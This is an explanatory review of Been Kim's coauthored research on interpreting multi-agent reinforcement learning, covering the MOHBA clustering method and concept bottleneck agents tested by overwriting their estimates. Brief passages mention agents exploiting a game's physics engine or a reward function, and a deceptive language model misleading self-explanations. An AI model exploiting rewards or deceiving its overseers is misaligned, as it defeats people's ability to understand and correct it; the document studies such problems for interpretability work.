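# Been Kim's coauthored work on interpreting the behavior of multi-agent reinforcement learning systems

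## Why reward does not show how a group of agents behaves

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in one shared environment, where each agent's actions change the situation the others face. Reward measures how well these agents perform but gives people little idea of how they behave. In 2022 Been Kim, an interpretability researcher who is now a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, coauthored two papers on this problem.

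A few terms are needed first. At each step t the environment is in some state s_t, which in a simple game might be just the positions of the players. Every agent i picks an action, and the combined actions a_t move the environment to its next state. The rule by which an agent picks is its policy, here a neural network. It is usually written π^i(a^i | s), the probability that agent i takes action a^i in state s. One run of the game from start to finish is an episode, and the full record of an episode is a trajectory:

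τ = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_T)

An agent's return is the sum of the rewards it collects in an episode. Training aims to raise the return, so researchers usually track progress by plotting it, but the plot leaves out nearly all the information in the trajectory.

### Three agents and three hills

*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) opens with a simple example. Three agents start at the origin of a two-dimensional map, equally far from three hills. At each of 50 steps, an agent applies a small force to move, and it earns reward for climbing any of the hills. With two coordinates and two force components per agent at each step, an episode produces about 600 numbers, which the return reduces to one per agent.

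The researchers trained the group from scratch 50 times, for 100,000 steps each time, and saved a trajectory every 200 steps. Two of the runs, A and B, finished with similar returns but followed quite different paths on the map. Agent 1 behaved the same way in both runs, while agents 0 and 2 behaved differently. Someone who had only the learning curves might well miss these differences.

The reward, as the paper describes it, does not depend on which hill an agent climbs or on whether another agent is already there. Three agents can be assigned to three hills in 27 ways, and if the hills all give the same reward, these cannot be told apart by their return.

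The example is deliberately simple, and the choice of hill matters little. Two runs out of fifty show that returns can hide a difference, but not how often they do. Omidshafiei and colleagues also point to OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, in which teams of hiders and seekers changed strategy substantially while the reward curve stayed smooth. Some of those agents learned to exploit the game's physics engine, which a developer would want to know. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, a separate team, likewise argue in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* that relying only on returns may obscure how agents behave.

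Reward may not show whether agents in a cooperative game are cooperating, which can be what a researcher wants to know. Two agents might earn a good team reward by working together, or they might have found some other way to exploit the reward function. Until recently, researchers mainly had to inspect the agents' behavior themselves. They watched recordings of hide-and-seek and labeled the strategies by hand, and they counted passes in simulated football. This is slow, and counting passes helps only someone who already suspects that passing matters.

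### Explaining networks through concepts

Kim had previously worked on image classifiers, which have a similar gap because a network may give the right label for a reason nobody intended. A popular way to look for the reason is a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its importance to the prediction. But people do not think in pixels, and each map covers only one picture. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed explaining predictions through concepts that people can understand, such as stripes.

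Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), works on a network that someone has already trained. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to the label "zebra". The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activity of one internal layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of recordings. The direction at right angles to its dividing boundary, v, stands for "striped" inside the network. For each zebra picture x, the analyst computes how the zebra score h would change if the layer's activity f(x) moved slightly in that direction:

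S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Any batch of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields some direction v. TCAV therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and accepts a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought to specify. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which Kim coauthored, presents an algorithm designed to find concepts automatically. It cuts pictures of one class into segments at three resolutions, groups the segments that produce similar activity in the network, discards outliers, and ranks the groups by TCAV score. People found the resulting groups coherent. When asked to spot the odd picture out, about 30 participants were right 99% of the time, compared with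 97% for concepts that humans had labeled.

Some of the discoveries were reassuring, such as that the lettering on a police van mattered to the label "police van" and the asphalt under it did not. But for basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of 50 training pictures checked, 48 contained a jersey. The classifier's accuracy would not have revealed this, just as the returns could not show which agent had climbed which hill.

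AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it was not trained to use human concepts. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, which Kim coauthored, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained simple probes to predict many human chess concepts, such as passed pawns and king safety, from the network's internal activity at every block and at many points in training. Many concepts were easier to predict from this activity than from the board as the network receives it, which suggests that the network computes something close to them. The concepts that best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position also changed during training, from material (the pieces each side has left) early on to king safety and mobility much later.

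McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe measures a correlation between a concept and the network's activity, and cannot show that the network uses the concept to choose a move. This limit applies to any method that only observes the network, and it is a large part of why one of the 2022 papers used intervention.

### Why several agents are harder than one picture

A classifier makes one decision about one input, while an agent makes a long series of decisions, and a single action may make sense only as part of a plan. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) write in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that explaining reinforcement learning differs from explaining a classifier because past, present and future actions may all relate to some long-term goal. They note that the earlier AlphaZero study had not considered sequences of moves.

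Behavior is much harder to understand with more agents. Three agents with only four possible moves each have 64 joint actions at every step, which gives about 10^90 possible sequences over 50 steps. In *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues call the task "combinatorially more complex" than understanding individual, static decisions. The number of sequences is only part of the difficulty, since most of them never occur. The agents also react to one another. An agent that waits by a doorway may be blocking it, holding it for a teammate, or stuck, and its own actions may look identical in all three cases.

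Tools for interpreting image models do not carry over neatly to reinforcement learning. An image can be split into segments that often show a recognizable thing, such as a wheel, but a trajectory has no obvious parts of this kind. Omidshafiei and colleagues remark that such a division is less natural in reinforcement learning.

### Watching and intervening

Kim coauthored *Beyond Rewards*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, with Shayegan Omidshafiei, Andrei Kapishnikov, Yannick Assogba and Lucas Dixon. All five were at Google Research at the time. *Beyond Rewards* describes a method called MOHBA (Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer), which sorts recorded trajectories into clusters of similar behavior, both for the group and for each agent. It needs no reward signal and no access to the agents' networks.

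The paper on concept-based understanding, by Niko Grupen, Natasha Jaques, Kim and Omidshafiei, appeared at the same conference's Deep Reinforcement Learning Workshop. It introduces new agents that first estimate named concepts, such as a teammate's position, and then act only on those estimates. This lets an experimenter overwrite an estimate and measure what changes. The detailed results come from Chapter 4 and Appendix A.2 of Grupen's Cornell dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023). Chapter 4 has the same title as the workshop paper.

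Suppose that in every recording, agent 2 ends up on a hill that agent 0 has left free. Agent 2 may be tracking agent 0 and avoiding it, or each may have settled on a particular hill during training and ignore the other. More recordings of the same kind will not show which explanation is right, but changing agent 2's estimate of where agent 0 is, and seeing whether agent 2 changes course, could.

That kind of test requires someone to choose the concepts in advance and build the agents around them, so it can't be used on agents that another team has already trained. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) raise a related objection to interpretable-by-design agents in general. They write that most trained multi-agent models remain hard to interpret, and that building interpretability into the model has limited scalability and flexibility for complex tasks. They prefer to explain trained models directly.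 MOHBA also works on existing agents, but it doesn't examine their internals.

The claims in both papers belong to all the coauthors, not to Kim alone. Omidshafiei is first author of one paper and a coauthor of the other.

### Kim's own account

Kim explained the two papers to students in March 2023, in a guest lecture for CS224N, Stanford's course on natural language processing. In her slides, *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines* (Kim, 2023), she presented them as two ways to study a "new species". A biologist can study an unfamiliar animal by watching it from a distance or by changing something and seeing how it responds. *Beyond Rewards* takes the first approach, an observational study, and the concept paper takes the second, a controlled study.

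The slides list weak points under the heading "dirty laundry". MOHBA does not name the clusters it finds, so people have to explore and name them. If a cluster represents behavior too complex for people to understand, the method does not help. Anyone who has the rewards and the agents' internal representations should use them. The concept-based agents matched the performance of ordinary ones only after some tuning, and somebody has to define the concepts beforehand and have their true values available for training.

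Asked about practical uses in *Model Interpretability & Editing* (2023), the recorded version of the lecture, Kim said that the biggest risk in a deployed system is something nobody expected. Tools for exploring behavior are meant for faults that have no test yet, since a developer who has a test for a fault will catch it before release. This argument supports MOHBA better than it supports the concept-based agents, because an experimenter can overwrite only the concepts on the list in those agents.

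Kim's larger ambition in the lecture is for people to learn from machines how they arrive at moves like move 37, the running example, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which startled the expert commentators. Kim said that solving this would in a way cover AI safety too, because finding out a system's real goals requires a meaningful conversation with it. This is more a hope than an argument, and the agents in the 2022 papers cannot hold a conversation.

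Kim's later work examines how people can learn from AI systems. Schut and colleagues, with Kim as a coauthor, extracted concepts from AlphaZero that did not appear in human games and showed examples to four top grandmasters, who then got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions built on the same ideas. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for what machines have learned. A familiar word can lead people to see what they expect. For a neuron that responds to something like sentiment, they suggest giving its concept a new label, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human notion. The warning also applies to the 2022 papers, since an analyst who labels one of MOHBA's clusters "cooperation" adds an interpretation that was not in the data.

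*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should help explain themselves. The model would converse with a person, keep track of what that person does and does not understand, and teach accordingly. The paper acknowledges that this approach relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behavior in a deceptive one, so it suggests that methods that inspect a model's internals may suit high-stakes uses better. It also suggests combining the two by having researchers question a model while they alter its internals, as the 2022 concept paper did with agents that could not answer questions. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the alterations reveal.

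In 2026 Kim helped organize *Foundations of Interpretability*, a week-long workshop at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, and gave an opening-day talk, *Changing Shapes*, on interpretability and the future of human agency. The workshop's overview warns that human bias can mislead the field, since even an untrained network can produce explanations that look compelling but carry no information. An attractive plot of behavior clusters could mislead in the same way unless it can be checked against something independent.

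## Finding patterns in recorded behavior

MOHBA produces one map for the whole group and one for each agent, on which trajectories with similar behavior should lie close together. The recorded trajectories can come from many training runs with different algorithms and random seeds. Omidshafiei and colleagues note that the method could also analyze people, or agents that explore out of curiosity, because the recordings don't need to include rewards.

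### How MOHBA works

A position on a map comes from a latent vector, a short list of numbers (four or eight in these experiments) that a neural network learns as a summary of a trajectory. A joint encoder converts the states and actions of all the agents into a joint vector, z_ω. A local encoder produces a local vector, z_α^i, for each agent i, and in the code printed in *Appendix for ‘Beyond Rewards’* it uses only that agent's states and actions. Both encoders process the sequence forwards and backwards, so each vector summarizes the whole episode.

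To reproduce what the agents did, a decoder then takes the state and agent i's local vector at each step and outputs probabilities for agent i's action. The state alone is often not enough to predict the action. For example, an agent at the start of the hill-climbing game may be about to head for any of the three hills. The local vector has to supply the choice of hill, so episodes in which an agent makes the same choice tend to get similar vectors.

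Training maximizes this objective, averaged over the recorded trajectories τ:

J = E[ Σ_{t,i} log π^i(a_t^i | s_t, z_α^i) ] − β ( E[ Σ_i KL( q(z_α^i | τ) ‖ p(z_α^i | z_ω) ) ] + KL( q(z_ω | τ) ‖ p(z_ω) ) )

Here q is the probability distribution over vectors that an encoder outputs, and p is a prior, the model's distribution before it processes the trajectory. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another.

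- The sum of logarithms is the reconstruction term. It grows when the decoder gives high probability to the actions that the agents actually took.
- The local penalty compares each agent's local vector, as inferred from the trajectory, with a prediction made from the joint vector alone.
- The joint penalty keeps the joint vectors close to a mixture of eight bell-shaped clusters, whose positions the model also learns.

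The number β sets the weight of both penalties, and the researchers kept it small, at 0.0001 or 0.01.

The local penalty links the two levels. The decoder does not receive the joint vector, so that vector cannot directly help predict actions. It can help only by making the local vectors predictable, and to do this it must encode which individual behaviors occur together. Without the local penalty, nothing in training would lead the joint encoder to record information about the agents.

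This design assumes that an agent's actions depend on the joint vector only through the agent's own local vector. Omidshafiei and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that such agents commonly share information during training but afterwards act only on their own observations. The assumption would fit less well if a central controller chose all the agents' actions together.

To draw the maps, the researchers run every trajectory through both encoders and reduce the resulting vectors to two dimensions. An analyst then selects a cluster and looks at the trajectories in it. In the hill-climbing task, one cluster on the joint map held episodes from early in training, before the agents had settled on a hill. In another, all three agents climbed the same hill. Each agent's own map had three prominent clusters, which reflected its choice of hill.

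### A game with three good outcomes

The coordination game is a clearer test of whether the joint map captures how agents fit together. Two agents move around a flat area that contains two circular regions, A and B. At each of 50 steps, both agents receive the same reward, which depends on where they are:

| | Agent 1 in A | Agent 1 in B | Agent 1 outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 in A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
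| Agent 0 in B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 0 outside | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Omidshafiei and colleagues ran training 50 times and gave MOHBA 20,000 of the resulting trajectories. Each agent's map showed two behaviors, going to A and going to B. The two agents' behaviors could combine in four ways, but the joint map had only three main clusters: (A,A), (A,B) and (B,A). The missing pair, (B,B), earns nothing. The joint vectors therefore captured which behaviors occurred together.

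MOHBA can also track one pair of agents through training. In one run, the pair settled on a joint behavior. In another, the pair kept switching between two joint clusters. The local maps from that second run showed that agent 0 had settled while agent 1 kept changing its preference, which accounts for the switching.

MOHBA located the change, but its maps do not show why agent 1 kept switching. The reward table suggests a reason. Agent 0 does the same thing in only two of the three joint clusters, (A,A) and (A,B), so it must have settled on A. Agent 1 then earns 1 in either region, so it gains nothing by settling.

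### What the hierarchy adds

The researchers compared MOHBA with two simpler models. One is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step. It learns to predict the agents' next actions, and its final internal state serves as the summary of the trajectory. The other is a flat variational autoencoder (VAE), which resembles MOHBA but has no local vectors, so its decoder predicts every agent's actions from the joint vector. Lower numbers are better in both halves of the table:

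| | Action-prediction loss, hills | Action-prediction loss, game | Spread within clusters, hills | Spread within clusters, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Flat VAE | 6.9 | 5.0 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MOHBA | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

MOHBA predicted actions best in both environments, though its lead over the LSTM in the coordination game was modest. Its clusters were about as tight as the flat VAE's. *Appendix for ‘Beyond Rewards’* reports that the flat VAE also found the three joint clusters in the coordination game, while the LSTM did not. The hierarchy is therefore not needed to find group behaviors, but it adds the local maps, which let the researchers trace the flipping pair to agent 1.

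MOHBA's gain in prediction is harder to interpret. The flat VAE has to fit all the agents into one vector of four or eight numbers, while MOHBA gives each agent a vector of that size. Longer vectors lowered the loss in MOHBA itself, so some of its advantage may come from using more numbers. A flat VAE with a vector as long as all of MOHBA's local vectors combined would be a fairer comparison, but the researchers did not test one. The LSTM is at a different disadvantage because it predicts each action before it happens, whereas MOHBA's vectors summarize an episode that includes the actions to be predicted.

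Good prediction also does not guarantee good clusters. Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to group the trajectories of single agents by the policy that produced them. One of their models, like MOHBA, compresses a trajectory into a vector and reconstructs the actions from it. In two of their environments, a lower loss did not correspond to clusters that better matched the true policies. In one of these, the policies differed only near the start, so one network could imitate them all with little error without distinguishing between them.

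### Attaching concepts to directions

To check whether the joint map reflects a specific property, such as how far the agents spread out, Omidshafiei and colleagues adapted a method for explaining classifiers that Yeh, Kim and others had published in 2020.

They measured dispersion on the hills as the sum of the agents' distances from their common center at the end of an episode, and divided the trajectories into five classes from low to high dispersion. They then grouped the joint vectors into 16 clusters and treated each cluster's center as a candidate concept, a direction c_j in the latent space. They scored each trajectory on its similarity to every concept, setting low similarities to zero, and trained a small network to predict the dispersion class from these scores alone.

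The network's accuracy on trajectories held back from training is the completeness score, η. A high score means that the concepts together contain most of what is needed to predict the property. ConceptSHAP then divides the credit among them. For class k and m concepts, the credit of concept c_j is

λ_j = Σ_{S ⊆ C∖{c_j}} [ (m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m! ] · [ η_k(S ∪ {c_j}) − η_k(S) ]

Here C is the full set of concepts, S is any subset that leaves out c_j, and η_k is the accuracy on class k. The formula adds c_j to every subset of the other concepts and averages the gain in accuracy. With 16 concepts, each concept has 32,768 such subsets, so the researchers used an approximation.

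Accuracy was 54.27% for dispersion and 60.98% for the agents' total return, which the researchers tested in the same way with 24 concepts. Guessing would give 20% if the five classes held equal numbers of trajectories. The paper calls them "equal-sized bins", which could also mean equal ranges of values. Some classes might then hold more trajectories than others, and always guessing the fullest class would beat 20%. This matters most for return, since about 76% of the hill-climbing trajectories earned at least half of the highest return observed.

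The top concepts for dispersion made sense. For the lowest class, the nearest trajectories had agents barely moving from the center. In the next class they all climbed one hill, in the class after that they spread over two, and in the two highest classes they covered all three. But the analyst had to choose dispersion beforehand, and could have calculated it directly from the agents' positions. The test shows that the joint vector retains some information about dispersion but, as with the AlphaZero probes, it doesn't show that the agents were trying to spread out.

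### Several agents in one body

In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, one agent controls the back leg and another the front leg. The researchers collected 100,000 trajectories from 30 training runs and compared examples from different clusters of the agents' joint behavior. In one, the cheetah bounced with its torso arched up, and in another it stayed low with its torso arched down. These two examples were close together in the back leg's local map but far apart in the front leg's. This matched video frames in which the torsos were aligned, where the front leg was more extended in the first example.

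*Appendix for ‘Beyond Rewards’* describes a more surprising result from a four-legged robot with one agent per leg. In one cluster with medium returns, one agent had learned a reasonably good walking motion while the other three did not move. A researcher who looked only at the team's return could easily have mistaken this for mediocre teamwork.

These examples are persuasive, but the researchers picked them by hand, and the number of clusters depends partly on the settings. In HalfCheetah, longer latent vectors tended to produce more joint clusters. Results from other methods also depend on their settings. In *Learning from the Test* (2026), which groups the trajectories of single agents by a direct measure of distance, the number of behavior patterns always fell as the threshold for merging them rose. Even at the highest threshold, a simulated walking robot had hundreds of patterns. *'Explaining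 RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study of an earlier clustering method, reports that one behavior appeared as a cluster when the method was given 60 trajectories but not when it was given 250. The researchers who ran the study also disagreed with the original interpretation of some clusters and found the HalfCheetah clusters hard to assess.

Omidshafiei and colleagues list the storage and computing power their method needs as a limitation, because following behavior throughout training means saving many trajectories. They suggest a version that learns continuously and discards old data, or one that saves an episode only when it differs from known clusters.

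### Sorting hide-and-seek strategies

The hide-and-seek experiment is the strongest test in the paper because OpenAI, rather than the researchers, had trained the agents and labeled their behavior. OpenAI had released saved copies of the agents from different points in training, and the researchers chose four, labeled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They recorded 100 episodes from each, with two hiders and two seekers in random starting positions, and trained MOHBA on all 400 together, without the labels.

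When the researchers colored the maps by label, the colors formed clusters on both the joint map and the agents' own maps. For the seekers, running and chasing were far apart. Although ramp use comes between fort building and ramp defense in training, those two were slightly closer together than ramp use and ramp defense. The researchers suggest this is because the seekers have trouble finding the hiders during both fort building and ramp defense.

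However, the labels describe saved policies rather than individual episodes. Every episode from the fort-building policy is labeled fort-building, even if no agent built a fort in it. MOHBA could therefore match the labels by detecting some other difference between the policies, such as how fast the agents move. The experiment shows that MOHBA can largely separate four sets of agents, but not that it recognizes four strategies.

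The match also rests on plots, without a score. Hu and colleagues measured theirs with normalized mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when the clusters are unrelated to the true labels and 1 when they match perfectly:

NMI(C, L) = 2 I(C, L) / (H(C) + H(L))

Here I is the information that the clusters C and the labels L share, and H is entropy, a measure of how varied each one is. One of their methods trains an imitation policy for each cluster, moves every trajectory to the policy most likely to have produced it, and repeats. It scored at least 0.92 in six of eight environments, but only 0.12 and 0.02 in the other two. An ordinary VAE followed by clustering never scored above 0.10. That VAE is not MOHBA, and the tests used single agents, but its low scores are a good reason to want a score for hide-and-seek. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*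 (2026) reports NMI and a second clustering score for a multi-agent problem, to support a similar colored plot of 12 partner policies.

A score would still need care because recordings can permit several equally valid groupings, as Hu and colleagues prove. If two trajectories never pass through the same state, one policy could have produced both. Poupart and colleagues call for robust evaluation protocols for methods that interpret trained agents, since the true explanation is usually unknown.

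### From clusters to explanations

MOHBA gives each agent one vector per episode, so an agent that defends a ramp and then runs away is still represented by a single point. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) divide recordings of single agents into shorter segments. Their model turns stretches of states and actions into discrete codes, and groups codes that are similar or often follow one another. They then train an imitation policy on each group and explain a new action by finding the policy that most closely matches it. In the submarine game Seaquest, the groups included recognizable behaviors such as refilling oxygen, but three separate groups could be described only as varied exploration. They report high accuracy in explaining actions but support this with examples rather than a number. They also tuned the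 grouping to be interpretable to people, so the groups' interpretability is weaker evidence that they are real.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, object that this explains an action by the behavior it belongs to but doesn't explain the behavior. The same is true of MOHBA's clusters. Rachum and colleagues propose defining a behavior as a function m(π) that measures how strongly a policy π shows it. For a self-driving car that tailgates, m could be the average probability that it does not slow down when close to the car ahead. One could then ask which training experiences raised that number. This requires access to the policy and a behavior that someone has already specified, so it could be used after a method like MOHBA but could not replace it. Rachum and colleagues did not implement any explanations, and they call it an open question whether explaining behaviors helps people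 understand agents.

Omidshafiei and colleagues did not test MOHBA on users. The nearest evidence comes from a study of a single robot arm. In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) cluster short stretches of recordings of the arm and draw a graph showing which behavior leads to which and how often each ends in success. They asked 18 people to study 60 recordings per task and decide what new training data to collect. Sixteen preferred the graph to videos, and people rated the work as 37.6% less effort with the graph, but their decisions were not reliably better or worse. People can watch 60 videos but could hardly watch MOHBA's 25,000 hill-climbing episodes, so a summary might matter more there.

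Unlike MOHBA, behavior graphs normally use the robot policy's internal activity. In her lecture, Kim advised using such information when it is available, but the robot results only partly support this. On average across three ways of processing the data, internal activity identified the robot's subtasks better than its joint readings did, with scores of 0.226 and 0.132. But the joint readings did slightly better with the processing that Bauer and colleagues prefer for their graphs.

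People also have to name the clusters, and Omidshafiei and colleagues warn that misinterpreting them could cause harm. Agents built on language models leave records in words, which makes naming easier to automate. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model labels passages of an agent's thoughts and actions from a list made in advance, and proposes a new label when none fits. The labels are readable from the start, but the list may steer the analysis toward behavior people already expect.

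Other researchers use patterns in recorded behavior to build better teams. Omidshafiei and colleagues had suggested that agents could learn joint behaviors from recordings and reuse them in related tasks. Similarly, *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery*, by Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, uses autoencoders to extract coordination patterns among subgroups of agents as reusable skills. *ExRole* (2026) studies teams of language models. It summarizes each recorded turn as 30 numbers, clusters similar turns into roles, and converts the roles into written instructions for later episodes.

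## Testing for cooperation by overwriting an agent's estimates of its teammate

A recording can show two agents sharing the work in a kitchen, but not whether either agent keeps track of the other. The concept-based agents of Grupen and colleagues let researchers test this.

Their design comes from supervised learning. In 2020 Koh, Kim and others introduced concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then produce an answer from those predictions. A model that grades arthritis from a knee scan might first estimate the joint's spacing and whether there are bone spurs. A doctor who notices a wrong estimate can correct it, and the model recalculates the grade.

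### How a concept bottleneck policy works

A concept bottleneck policy (CBP) applies this idea to an agent. One network, f_i, turns agent i's observation o_i into concept estimates ĉ_i. A second network, π_i^act, chooses an action from those estimates alone:

π_i(a_i | o_i) = π_i^act(a_i | ĉ_i), where ĉ_i = f_i(o_i)

In the cooking experiments, an agent observes its own position and orientation and a picture of the 5-by-5 patch of grid cells around it. It estimates where each agent is, which way each one faces, and whether each is holding a tomato, a dish or soup. It also estimates the positions of the tomatoes and dishes and the state of the cooking pot. The agents have no memory, so an agent can only guess the state of a teammate outside its patch.

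Training minimizes a combined loss:

L_CBP = L_RL + λL_C, where L_C = Σ_j L_j(c_j, ĉ_j)

L_RL is the loss of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, here PPO (proximal policy optimization). L_C adds up the errors L_j in the concept estimates, measured against true values c_j from the simulator. L_j is the squared error for a numerical concept, such as a position, and the log loss for a yes-or-no concept. λ sets the weight of the concept loss.

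The agent receives no reward for accurate estimates. L_C adjusts the network directly, while PPO evaluates actions using only the game's rewards, such as those for delivering soup. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* explains that this design was deliberate, because agents rewarded for accuracy might avoid situations where the concepts are hard to estimate.

The researchers trained ten policies at each of nine values of λ, from 0.01 to 10. Up to λ = 0.5, the agents performed as well as ordinary PPO agents with the same architecture. Above 0.75 their performance fell, and at 5 and higher it dropped to zero in every environment except the easiest kitchen. At these values, the concept loss dominates training and the agents hardly learn from reward.

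### Two ways to run a kitchen

A concept intervention replaces one or more of an agent's estimates while it acts, in the simplest case with zero. Its effect is the difference in expected reward:

D = E[ Σ_t r(s_t, π_i^act(ĉ)) ] − E[ Σ_t r(s_t, π_i^act(c̄)) ]

Here ĉ is the agent's own list of estimates, and c̄ is the same list after the replacement. If an agent relies on its estimate of its teammate's position, overwriting that estimate should make D large.

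The main test used Collaborative Cooking, a Melting Pot game in which agents put tomatoes in a pot and deliver the soup. The basic kitchen has ingredients and tools on both sides, so a pair can split the work or each agent can cook alone. The researchers ran each of the ten policies trained at λ = 0.1 for 100 trajectories with five random seeds, overwriting all of each agent's estimates about its teammate.

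In one team, one agent collected tomatoes at the bottom of the kitchen while the other carried dishes and soup at the top. This team's reward collapsed under the intervention. In another team, the agents cooked separately on opposite sides, and the intervention did not reduce their reward. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* calls the test accurate and reliable, but supports this with one example of each kind of team and gives no error rate.

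The researchers also averaged the effect over all the policies trained in each of four kitchens. Reward fell to near zero for every policy in the "impassable" kitchen, where a divider separates the agents and each can reach only some of the ingredients, so they have to pass items across. In two kitchens where passing items is efficient but optional, reward fell substantially but not to zero. The drop was much smaller in the basic kitchen, where some teams cooperate and others don't. An intermediate average drop could therefore mean that every team relies on cooperation a little or that a few rely on it completely.

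### Which way the teammate is facing

To find out what the cooperating agents were tracking, the researchers overwrote the agents' estimates of their teammates, one concept at a time. Only the teammate's orientation mattered, which is odd because one would expect its position or what it is carrying to matter too. When the researchers trained new agents without the orientation concept, those agents relied mainly on whether the teammate had soup. The researchers conclude that such teams depend on narrow conventions, which may be one reason they often work badly with unfamiliar partners.

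Orientation is plausibly useful because it roughly indicates which part of the job the tomato-picking agent is doing. That agent mostly faced south, toward the tomatoes, or east, toward the pot. The result doesn't show that the agents ignored everything else. If two estimates contain overlapping information, a policy may still work without either one, and overwriting them one at a time would then make both look unimportant.

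The researchers worried that the replacement value might have disrupted the agents' behavior. A network can behave erratically on inputs unlike any in its training, so the reward could have fallen even if the agents had not been using orientation to cooperate. To check, they recorded the scores that an agent's network typically gave the four compass directions when its teammate faced its most common direction. They used these scores as a familiar replacement, then rearranged them to indicate each of the other directions, some of which the teammate rarely faced. Performance fell in every case.

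This check covers unfamiliar values but not unfamiliar combinations. A teammate may often face south, but rarely while standing beside the pot on the east side. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, warn that changing one concept without the others that normally go with it can create such combinations. They tested models that classify birds using 50 concepts plus an extra channel for other information. One version had been trained to perform well when someone corrected every concept, and correcting them all slightly reduced its average loss. But when they corrected the concepts one by one in random order, 91.2% of the sequences at some point raised the loss above its level with no corrections. The increases were small, so this problem alone probably doesn't explain a collapse in performance in the kitchen,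 though it could contribute to smaller drops.

### Exposing lazy agents

The same method can show whether an agent is contributing. The researchers overwrote an agent's estimates about itself, including its position and orientation, reasoning that a productive agent needs them to work. When both agents were contributing, the team's reward fell sharply. When one agent never moved, overwriting made no difference. Reward fell a little in a third team, where only one agent was productive but both shared a workspace.

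*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* interprets the size of the drop as a "degree of laziness". But the third team's results suggest that the drop could reflect new interference instead of lost work, because an agent with overwritten estimates might get in its partner's way. Comparing the agent's normal behavior with standing still would be more direct, and it would work on agents without a concept bottleneck.

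### Extra information in the estimates

All these tests assume that overwriting an estimate removes only the concept it is named for. Concept leakage breaks this assumption. The orientation estimate consists of scores for the four directions, and small variations in those scores could encode something else while the highest score still marks the right direction. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that standard training requires each component of the bottleneck to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding more, in the worst case the entire input. They propose a penalty that keeps each component predictable from its concept alone.

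Accurate estimates don't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team within the concept "young". It also notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect performance.

One way to look for leakage is to replace all the estimates with true values. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that this can make a leaky model less accurate, since the true values contain only the intended information. Grupen and his coauthors ran this test on their agents in Clean Up, a game about sharing a public resource, and found that reward dropped slightly. They concluded that some leakage may exist but that the estimates mostly encode the true concepts.

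The evidence is encouraging but limited. Substituting true values also corrects the agents' mistakes, which could raise the reward and partly hide a loss from leakage. The researchers report the test only for Clean Up, so the orientation estimates in the kitchen may still have carried information besides orientation. Substituting only the teammate's true orientation at every step in the kitchen would test this directly. If the reward stayed high, the agents would probably be using orientation itself.

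The kitchen experiments include one indirect check for leakage. The researchers trained some agents so that the reward loss could not alter the network that estimates concepts, which removes the incentive to encode other useful information in the estimates. These agents performed about as well as the others in the basic kitchen, so the original agents don't seem to have gained much from leakage.

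Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) propose two more direct measures in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. As *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes them, one measures how much more a concept's estimate reveals about the final answer than its true value does, and the other measures how much more two estimates reveal about each other than their true values do. Zero on both means no leakage, but a score near zero doesn't make a model interpretable. One design in that benchmark scored near zero because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

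### What a fall in reward can show

Even if the estimates contain only information about the teammate and the replacement values don't disrupt the policy in other ways, a fall in reward shows only that the policy uses that information. It might use it just to avoid collisions. For example, two agents cooking separately in a narrow kitchen could lose reward when their estimates are overwritten because they bump into each other. Most people would not call their behavior teamwork, although the agents do adjust to each other.

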